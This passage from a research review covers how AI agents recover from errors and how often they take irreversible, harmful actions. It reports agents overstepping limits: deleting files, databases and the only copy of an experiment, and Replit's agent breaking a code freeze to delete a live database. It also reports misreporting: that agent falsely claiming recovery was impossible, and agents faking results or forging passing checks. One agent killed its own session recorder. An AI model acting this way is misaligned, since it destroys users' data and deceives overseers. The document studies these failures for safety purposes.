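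### Contagion or difficulty

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that after a wrong step, the next one is 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong, and they interpret this as errors spreading. But a mixture of easy and hard runs produces the same ratio even if errors don't spread.

Suppose nine in ten software runs are easy, with 0.5% of their steps wrong, and one in ten is hard, with 45% wrong. Suppose also that within each run, every step is independent of the one before. If a researcher pools all the steps, a step is wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 41% of the time after a wrong one, which almost exactly matches the measured rates. In this example, a wrong step is a sign that the run is hard, but it doesn't cause the next error.

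This invented mixture doesn't fit the data either, because it would leave 77% of 30-step runs with no wrong step, compared with 54% in the data and 40% under the chain. For computer use, a mixture in which 18% of runs have 60% of their steps wrong and the rest have 0.5% matches the transition rates. It would leave about 70% of runs with no wrong step, compared with 55% in the data and 20% under the chain. So the record probably contains both contagion and differences in difficulty, but we can't work out the proportions from the published rates. Sinha and colleagues' experiment with planted wrong totals showed contagion directly.

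Two language models also judged whether each mistake was fresh or a consequence of an earlier one. According to the main judge, the share of fresh mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of the run to 39% in the last. Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. This fits the idea that a wrong belief early on leads to a string of failed commands. However, the share of fresh mistakes would fall in any case, because later mistakes have more earlier ones that could have caused them. The judges agreed only moderately on this question (a kappa of 0.64), and a judge that reads the earlier mistake first may be too likely to label it the cause.

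### Correct steps in a failed run

The two measures of recovery seem to contradict each other. In computer use, agents return to correct steps after 2.4 steps on average, yet they fail the task 81% of the time.

The labels measure whether a decision was reasonable given what the agent knew. If an agent installs the wrong version of a library and then writes ten sensible functions for that version, the first step is labelled a mistake and the next ten are labelled correct, even though the program will never run. Reading files after a bad edit counts as correct too. An agent can therefore be in the lost state of the three-state chain while its steps are labelled correct. As Rahman and colleagues measure it, b is the chance that the next decision is sensible, and making a sensible decision is easier than undoing the damage. About 84% of the failed runs in software engineering and computer use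 end on a step labelled correct.

We can roughly estimate how often a wrong spell ruins a task. Runs with a marked mistake contain an average of about 1.7 wrong spells in software engineering and 3.2 in computer use. If each spell cuts the chance of success by the same proportion, starting from the success rate of runs with no marked mistake, then each spell removes about 3% of the remaining chance in software engineering and 27% in computer use. (These percentages estimate c/(b + c), which was 1% in the worked example of the three-state chain.) Hard tasks inflate both estimates, for the reason given above, so the true figures are probably lower. Even so, repair seems to be nearly complete in software engineering and quite unreliable in computer use. This difference isn't apparent from the values of b, 60% and 42%.

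### Where the correction comes from

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between domains to feedback from the environment. Judging by their reasoning, software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases, but they still solved 72% of the tasks because failing tests or error traces revealed what they had missed and passing tests confirmed the fixes. Agents working in a terminal also get error messages, but they often have nothing like a test suite to confirm that the finished work is right.

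The explanation is plausible, but the study only observes runs and doesn't vary the feedback. The domains also differ in their tasks, and agents do better in software engineering even in runs without a marked mistake. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that the agent framework, the software that runs the model in a loop and executes its commands, makes no difference to how agents fail. But the frameworks in their corpus ran on different tasks, so the effect of the framework is hard to separate from that of the task. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that the framework often limits the length of task an agent can complete, and that the same model completes longer tasks in a better framework.

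*ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 agents that used the same framework but different models in a shared survival game for seven hours. The agents recovered from nearly everything that the game reported as an error. Every agent that ran out of food eventually fed itself, and every agent whose building site the game rejected eventually found a valid one. All but one of those that lacked materials or lost a fight later completed the craft or won another fight.

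The agents did worse when they got no signal that something was missing. Five agents built all 37 pieces of a shelter, but only three fitted the door lock, which takes two units of wood and one of stone and is described on the same page of the game's guide as the shelter. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, moved on to other things when the counter of pieces reached 37 out of 37. Lin and colleagues think the counter kept the agents' attention on the pieces, while the lock had no counter.

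Five builders in one run are little evidence, and an agent in an open-ended game may reasonably decide that it doesn't need a lock. But Rahman and colleagues' labels can't record an omission like this, because there is no step to mark. Some of the 588 failures without a labeled mistake may have happened this way.

Agents that eventually recover may also need many attempts. One agent, running on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, had its building site rejected 468 times before it got seven siting commands right. If each attempt counts as a step, its recovery probability was about 1.5%. In a game, the failed attempts take up time, but an agent that has to be right before it commits to an action might not have 468 attempts.

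Feedback helps an agent only if the agent can act on it. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) tests models on failed tool calls that the researchers made by altering correct ones. The open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, repaired at most 9.6% on the first try. Llama 3.1 8B repaired 6.8% within five tries, and 26.4% after training on examples of how to reflect on a failure and fix it. Agents may also need feedback most on their own mistakes. According to Li and Cai (2026) in *ReflectPO*, tests on a benchmark called ReflecTool-Bench showed that models are worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognising errors from elsewhere. Tsui found the same pattern within single answers.

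When the environment provides no feedback, another model could provide it, if that model can find the mistake. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to identify the first mistake in failed runs. The best chose the exact step in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs, though allowing an error of three steps raised the best scores to about 50%. A small model that they trained on the annotations located mistakes better. They used it to choose the most promising of several finished attempts at each task. On the 89 tasks of one version of Terminal-Bench, this raised success from 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.2%, or about seven more tasks. But this method discards bad runs rather than repairing them, and it requires tasks that an agent can safely attempt several times.

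### Other ways of counting repairs

Li and Cai recorded the natural errors of Qwen3 8B on two tool-use benchmarks. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, marked each wrong step and judged whether a later step corrected that error. This is closer to the everyday meaning of repair than judging whether the next step was sensible.

| | BFCL (calling functions over several turns) | τ²-Bench (customer service) |
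|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 16.3% | 28.7% |
| Wrong steps that the model later corrected | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Runs with errors in which it corrected them all | 18.0% | 3.4% |

The model corrected 19% of errors. It is far smaller than the models in the record of Rahman and colleagues, so the definition alone may not explain the gap between this figure and their 60%. Some corrections came without any error message. In one example, an agent had to set a budget equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan. It converted the sum to $2,857.14 but then entered 20,000. The software accepted the figure, but the agent noticed the wrong currency in its next round of reasoning and corrected the amount.

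Ordinary reinforcement learning made Qwen3 8B commit fewer errors but barely changed the share it corrected. This suggests that such training doesn't automatically teach recovery, at least in a small model. Li and Cai's own method returns to points where attempts at a task diverged or went in circles, adds a hint, and trains on the new attempts. It raised the share of corrected errors by only 2.5 percentage points more than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

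Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained Qwen3 8B to imitate a stronger agent's terminal runs, cutting off each example after about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. They tested the trained models on Terminal-Bench with eight attempts per task, then sorted the successful attempts by whether an expected failure had appeared and the agent had fixed it.

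| Length of training examples | Failure never appeared | Agent repaired the failure | Share with a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 17 | 61 | 78% |
| 8,000 | 25 | 72 | 74% |
| 12,000 | 29 | 82 | 74% |
| 16,000 | 27 | 83 | 75% |

Agents that had seen more of each example succeeded more often after an error, which Dang and colleagues interpret as better recovery. The examples were completed runs by a stronger agent, and a short cut-off removes the later parts, where that agent repairs its mistakes. But successes without an error also increased, and the share of successes that included a repair didn't. The table also leaves out attempts that met an error and failed, so it can't be used to calculate a recovery rate. With a 16,000-token cut-off, agents took more steps to succeed than with 12,000 and succeeded no more often, which suggests that agents can persist too long.

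In this experiment, about three quarters of the successes involved repairing an error. In Rahman and colleagues' record, only 23% of the solved computer-use runs contain a marked mistake. The difference in models could explain part of the gap, but the two studies also count different things. A command that fails because a program isn't installed is an error the agent can see and fix, and annotators might not call running the command a bad decision. If so, the routine errors that agents repair most easily are mostly left out of the 19% recovery rate.

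### Testing whether a chain fits

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) proposes a way to check whether a Markov chain, the kind of model that includes the two-state chain, describes an agent's runs. Its program groups steps into states by features such as the tool the agent used and whether it returned an error. It then counts how often each state leads to each of the others, to success, or to failure. The fitted chain gives the probability that the agent succeeds within d steps, which rises with d because the agent has more time to finish the same task. LeCun's curve is different because a larger n means a longer output to get right.

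The program runs two tests before using the chain. The first checks whether a model based on the last two states predicts the record better than the chain does, by enough to justify its extra parameters. The second compares the predicted time to success with the actual time in held-out runs. The first test could help separate contagion from difficulty in the labels of Rahman and colleagues. In the invented mixture of easy and hard software runs, a step that follows a wrong step is wrong 38% of the time if the step before the wrong one was correct, and 45% if it was also wrong. In a true two-state chain, both figures would be 41%.

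Tran-Truong and Le report a good fit on seven sets of runs, with predicted and observed success differing by at most 5.3 percentage points. These are controlled runs from what they call a simulation study, and they leave real SWE-bench runs for later work. Their estimates add one to every count so that no transition gets a probability of zero. A state that an agent has visited 1,000 times without failing still gets a failure probability of about 0.1%. This smoothing is sensible with little data, but it gives the estimated hazard rate a minimum above zero, and LeCun's conclusion depends on whether such a minimum exists.

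## Irreversible harm in agent runs and deployed systems

An agent can complete its task but destroy something valuable in the process. The recovery rates in the previous section don't count such damage, so Rahman and colleagues searched all 2,518 of their runs for unsafe actions, including successful runs.

### The safety audit

A keyword scan picked out actions that might be unsafe, and the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro then assessed each one in the context of the whole run. It recorded how severe the action was, whether the task needed it, whether it was reversible, and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk. The model flagged 65 actions, none of which the task needed. About 49 (75%) were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk.

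| Type of unsafe action | Number |
|---|---|
| Overwriting files | 19 |
| Deleting data | 17 |
| Destroying a database | 13 |
| Changing system controls | 6 |
| Killing processes | 6 |
| Other | 4 |

The human annotators had labelled 54% of these steps as correct. They were looking for decisions that lead away from a solution, and deleting somebody's files may not make the task harder. Test scores miss the damage for the same reason. Of the 1,147 runs that the benchmarks scored as solved, either 3 or 14 contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two language models judged them.

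The top of that range is nearly five times the bottom, and the two judges disagreed more about unsafe actions than about anything else they assessed. But Rahman and colleagues report that the judges agreed on what the actions were like, such as how few of them were necessary for the task. So the percentages are more reliable than the total of 65.

The keyword scan is another reason to doubt the count of 65. Rahman and colleagues write that a search for textual patterns would have missed 77% of the flagged actions, which seems inconsistent with using keywords to select the candidates. The scan may have used a much broader list of words. If it didn't, it probably missed many unsafe actions, and 65 is too low. The count would be too high if the judge misclassified routine cleanup as destructive.

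### From 65 actions to a risk per run

Even so, the audit allows a rough estimate of how often an organisation would see such an action. Suppose the 49 irreversible actions fell in 49 different runs. The rate is then 49/2,518, or 1.9% per run. If an organisation runs a similar agent 100 times and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one irreversible unsafe action is

1 − (1 − 49/2,518)^100 = 86%.

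The calculation assumes that the actions fell in different runs, which the audit doesn't establish. An agent that clears one directory when it runs short of space may well clear another, and if each affected run had two such actions, the rate would be halved. The calculation also assumes that Gemini's verdicts are correct. The table shows how much these two assumptions affect the rate. Its last two rows use only the solved runs, for which both judges' counts are available.

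| Assumption | Rate per run | At least one in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 49 actions in 49 runs | 1.9% | 86% |
| 49 actions in 25 runs | 1.0% | 63% |
| Solved runs only, higher count (14) | 1.2% | 71% |
| Solved runs only, lower count (3) | 0.3% | 23% |

The chance of at least one destructive action also depends on whether the runs are independent. Suppose that 1.9% of tasks always provoke a destructive action and the rest never do. An organisation that gives the agent 100 different tasks still has an 86% chance of at least one destructive action. If it repeats one task 100 times, the chance is only 1.9%, but if that task does provoke a destructive action, all 100 runs will include one. The expected number is 1.9 per 100 runs in both cases, so it is the safer figure to plan with.

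The estimate also assumes that the organisation's tasks and models resemble those in the record, which is mostly terminal work by 2025 models. Those agents worked in sandboxes, where damage doesn't matter. A newer model might be more careful on a machine that people depend on, or an agent with wider permissions might do more damage.

There were 49 unsafe actions in roughly 75,600 steps, or about one every 1,500 steps. At a constant rate, a run of 1,000 steps would have a 48% chance of containing at least one. But the rate is probably not constant, since Rahman and colleagues found that many unsafe actions came late in a long run, when the agent was clearing files or freeing resources to keep going.

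### Irreversible actions in ordinary use

Benchmarks can't measure how often agents take irreversible actions in real use. The best available figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) from its public API, which customers use to build its Claude models into their own software. Claude classified each call based on the call itself and the conversation before it. About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

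Most of these actions were probably what the customer wanted. The figure therefore measures how often agents take irreversible actions, whereas the audit looked for unwanted damage. The number of violations depends on both how often agents take these actions and the share that go wrong, and the study didn't measure that share. If one irreversible action in a thousand were a mistake, there would be eight mistakes per million tool calls.

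The 0.8% average also hides differences between kinds of work. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may read and edit files hundreds of times before anything leaves the machine. If only 0.1% of those calls were irreversible, the share in the other half would have to be about 1.5%. Because Anthropic sampled individual calls, agents that make many calls also count for more in the average than an agent that sends a customer one email after three look-ups.

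The 0.8% is far below the one in five agent tools that Waghmare and Sufi put in their most severe class, but most agent calls go to tools that change nothing or make only reversible changes.

Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data, so they relied on Claude's classifications and checked them against internal data where they could. Claude often couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and the researchers believe many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. The sample covers only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026.

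Anthropic also estimated that a human was involved in some way in 73% of the calls, which it regards as an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest goals and 67% for the most complex. No one has reported the share for the 0.8% of calls that were irreversible, where human involvement matters most.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Among new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By a user's 750th session, the share was over 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They had moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. This works well for a bad edit, which the user can stop and revert, but not for an email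 the agent has already sent.

Anthropic argues against rules requiring people to approve every action, because these would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This argument is much weaker against requiring approval only for irreversible actions, which would mean about eight requests per thousand calls, but it is hard to know which eight calls need approval. In the audit by Rahman and colleagues, agents acknowledged a risk in only about two of 65 unsafe actions, so an agent can't be relied on to ask. A list of forbidden commands would also miss most of these unsafe actions. Agents do sometimes ask, and about 11% of the times Claude Code stopped on its own were requests for approval or confirmation.

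### The Replit deletion

Even the people affected by an action may not know whether it can be undone. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes software from plain-language instructions. According to SaaStr's account, nine days into the work, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent ran the destructive commands after its database queries returned nothing. The preview and live versions of the app shared one database, which Lemkin's team hadn't expected.

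The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit couldn't roll databases back. On 18 July he posted that this was wrong and that "the rollback did work", in a message that LatestLY reproduces. The data was recoverable, but accounts differ on how it was restored. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while SFist (2025) reports that Replit restored it from a backup and attributed the agent's claim to hallucination.

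The agent had little basis for its claim. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. But The Stack pointed out that Replit's public guide for new users said a rollback also reverts database changes.

Recovering the data did not undo the violation of the freeze. The agent's false claim that the data could not be recovered was a further mistake, and could have made a temporary loss permanent. A person who believes such a claim has no reason to look for a backup, and may start rebuilding while the old copies expire. SaaStr writes that the agent's statement nearly prevented the recovery. An agent that wrongly promised that a backup existed would be even more dangerous, because it would encourage people to approve a deletion.

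In the audit, Gemini decided which of the 65 actions were irreversible by reading the record of each run, which may not show whether a copy exists elsewhere. A judge that read only the Replit agent's own statements would have had good reason to call the deletion irreversible. Some of the 49 may have been recoverable in the same way, although an agent could also have destroyed the only copy of something that looked replaceable.

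Restoring data can also lose newer changes. The rollback described in Replit's guide discards everything after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits. Replit's *Data recovery*, a later documentation page, describes daily snapshots of the live database as a cheaper complement to restoring it to a chosen moment. With daily snapshots alone, a restore can lose up to about a day of changes. The snapshots expire after a period the customer chooses, so someone has to notice the loss before then. Lemkin learned of his loss within days at most. In the solved runs from the audit, the test passed and no error appeared, so the data's owner would have had no reason to check.

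Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said that the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically. An agent that can reach only the development copy can't delete live records. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation and announced a mode for planning without touching code. NDTV reported that Masad offered Lemkin a refund. SaaStr praised the changes but noted that they still don't enforce a freeze, so a freeze would still depend on the agent following an instruction that it had ignored eleven times.

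### Repairs that do damage

Some of the harm in the audit came from attempts to recover. In one run, an agent building a software project got an error saying the disk was full and cleared the largest directory it could find. According to Rahman and colleagues, the directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and weeks of computation were lost. The agent then finished the project, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. Another agent deleted the packages installed in its environment, and a third killed the process that was recording its own session.

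The agent with the full disk did well by the measures in the previous section, because it reacted to the error message and completed the task. A person might have moved the directory or asked what it contained.

An agent that gets better at repair does not necessarily become safer. In the three-state chain, a period of error ends in permanent loss with probability c/(b + c). If training leads the agent to attempt twice as many repairs with the same care, b and c both double and the probability stays the same. The probability falls only if the attempts become more careful, and it can rise if the agent also starts trying bolder fixes. An agent that used to stop at a full disk but now works around it also takes risks in situations where it previously took none.

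A repair can also look complete when it isn't. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to fix an astronomy library and make a catalogue of image files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed, and the agent had to leave them unchanged so that the library could keep rejecting them. The agent ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six files with valid images. It later made new malformed files, and the library rejected them, but their contents didn't match the lost originals.

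Rahman and colleagues found that some agents also get past obstacles by faking results. These agents wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic test. A faked result need not destroy any data, but once somebody relies on it, the harm may spread beyond what the agent can undo.

### Checkpoints and transactions

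If an agent can't tell which actions are safe, the software around it can try to make more of them reversible. Databases have long done this with transactions, in which a program makes a group of changes provisionally, then either commits them all together or cancels them. If an agent deletes every row inside a transaction, the deletion does no harm until the agent commits it, so the agent or a checker has time to notice the mistake. After the commit, recovering the rows requires a saved copy.

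AgentRewind, which Zhuang and colleagues built, saves a checkpoint each time the language model is about to decide what to do next. Each checkpoint is a copy of the agent's context, meaning all the text the model works from, and of the files in the agent's workspace. The two have to match because the context describes what the agent has done to the files.

When an agent using AgentRewind concludes that it is stuck, it can ask to rewind. The system shows it earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each. The agent picks one and writes a note on what it has learned, such as which approach failed. AgentRewind then restores deleted or altered files, removes new ones, returns the context to its earlier state and adds the note. It copies the earlier steps from a log instead of rerunning them, so a message the agent sent before the checkpoint doesn't go out twice.

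In the astronomy task, an agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake with the six files. Rewinding to just before it ran the catalogue program restored the original files and kept its repairs to the library, and it then ran the program in the right mode. It met all ten requirements, while the agent that carried on from the damaged state met nine. A third agent, which started from scratch after each failure, got the original files back each time but lost its other work, and met eight requirements after 26 attempts.

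The table compares agents running GPT-5.4 with and without AgentRewind. Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks in which several requirements depend on the same files. Each of the first three rows uses a different agent framework.

| Test | Success without rewinding | Success with AgentRewind |
|---|---|---|
| MettleBench, mini-SWE-agent | 62.2% | 87.8% |
| MettleBench, FnCallAgent | 58.5% | 81.7% |
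| MettleBench, CodeAgent | 67.1% | 82.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 78.7% | 83.1% |
| 50 runs that had already got stuck | 8% | 30% |

The last row is the cleanest measurement of recovery. Zhuang and colleagues copied the final state of 50 failed runs and let the agent try again from identical copies, with and without the ability to rewind. In both conditions, the agent was told that the run had repeatedly failed and needed a different approach. It rescued 15 runs when it could rewind and 4 when it couldn't. The other 35 runs still failed with rewinding, so being able to rewind doesn't guarantee that the agent knows where to go back to or what to do differently.

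The size of the gain depends on the tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers built, it is about four more tasks out of 89, a difference that chance could produce. MettleBench favours rewinding more, because its tasks include routine operations that destroy information, such as rewriting a project's history or dropping a column from a table. Zhuang and colleagues show, however, that every task can be solved without going back. They also found that the advantage was small on tasks that took an ordinary agent few steps and much larger on longer ones.

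They then removed one part of the system at a time.

| What a rewind does | Success on MettleBench |
|---|---|
| Restores files and context, adds a note | 87.8% |
| Restores files and adds a note, keeps the old context | 65.9% |
| Restores files and context, adds no note | 51.2% |
| Restores the context and adds a note, leaves the files as they are | 43.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rewinding. When the system restored the context but left the files alone, the agent worked from an outdated description of the files. Without a note, the agent probably repeated the approach that had just failed.

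### What a rewind cannot reach

AgentRewind restores only the files in the workspace. Zhuang and colleagues state that it can't undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes to programs running elsewhere. Other systems restore more of the machine's state. For example, DeltaBox, which Zhuang and colleagues cite, also restores running processes in an agent's sandbox, but none of these systems can unsend an email.

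In the audit, 36 of the 65 unsafe actions (55%) overwrote files or deleted data, and AgentRewind could have restored these if they were in the workspace. It could have recovered the 13 destroyed databases only if their files were also there. It could not have reversed the 12 killed processes and changes to system controls. As a rough guide, if a similar system reversed 55% of irreversible actions, the illustrative rate of 1.9% per run would fall to about 0.9%, and the chance of at least one such action in 100 runs would fall from 86% to 58%.

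A checkpoint helps only if someone asks to restore it. AgentRewind depends on an outside check to detect that a run has stalled. In MettleBench, an automatic checker reports which requirement the agent has failed after each submission. The agent that cleared a full disk would have passed its test, so it would never have rewound. The checkpoint would still hold the lost experiment, but a person would have to know what was missing and recover it before the system deleted the checkpoint.

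Rewinding can also leave an agent unaware of what it has already done in the outside world. Suppose an agent sends a customer an invoice, gets stuck and returns to a checkpoint from before the invoice. The customer still has the invoice, but the agent's restored context doesn't include it. Unless the agent mentioned the invoice in its note, it may send another. The same kind of mismatch brought success down to 43.9% in the experiment, but here a better recorder would not fix it, because no checkpoint can restore the outside world. A system that rewinds agents with access to email or payments would need a separate list of outside effects that survives every rewind.

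An agent's reads are harder to reverse than its writes. If an agent opens files it had no right to see, restoring a backup doesn't help, because the files haven't changed. A rewind would remove the text from the agent's context, but the text would remain in the log used for the rewind and in any message the agent had already sent that included it.

Irreversible effects have to be prevented by stopping the action beforehand, which can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Zhuang and colleagues tested an agent with a safety model that reviewed every action in advance and rejected those it considered unsafe. With GPT-5.4, this agent completed markedly fewer MettleBench tasks than an agent with no reviewer. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it did about as well. Most of the reviewed actions were reversible, and the test doesn't show what would happen if the reviewer checked only the few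 actions with effects outside the machine.
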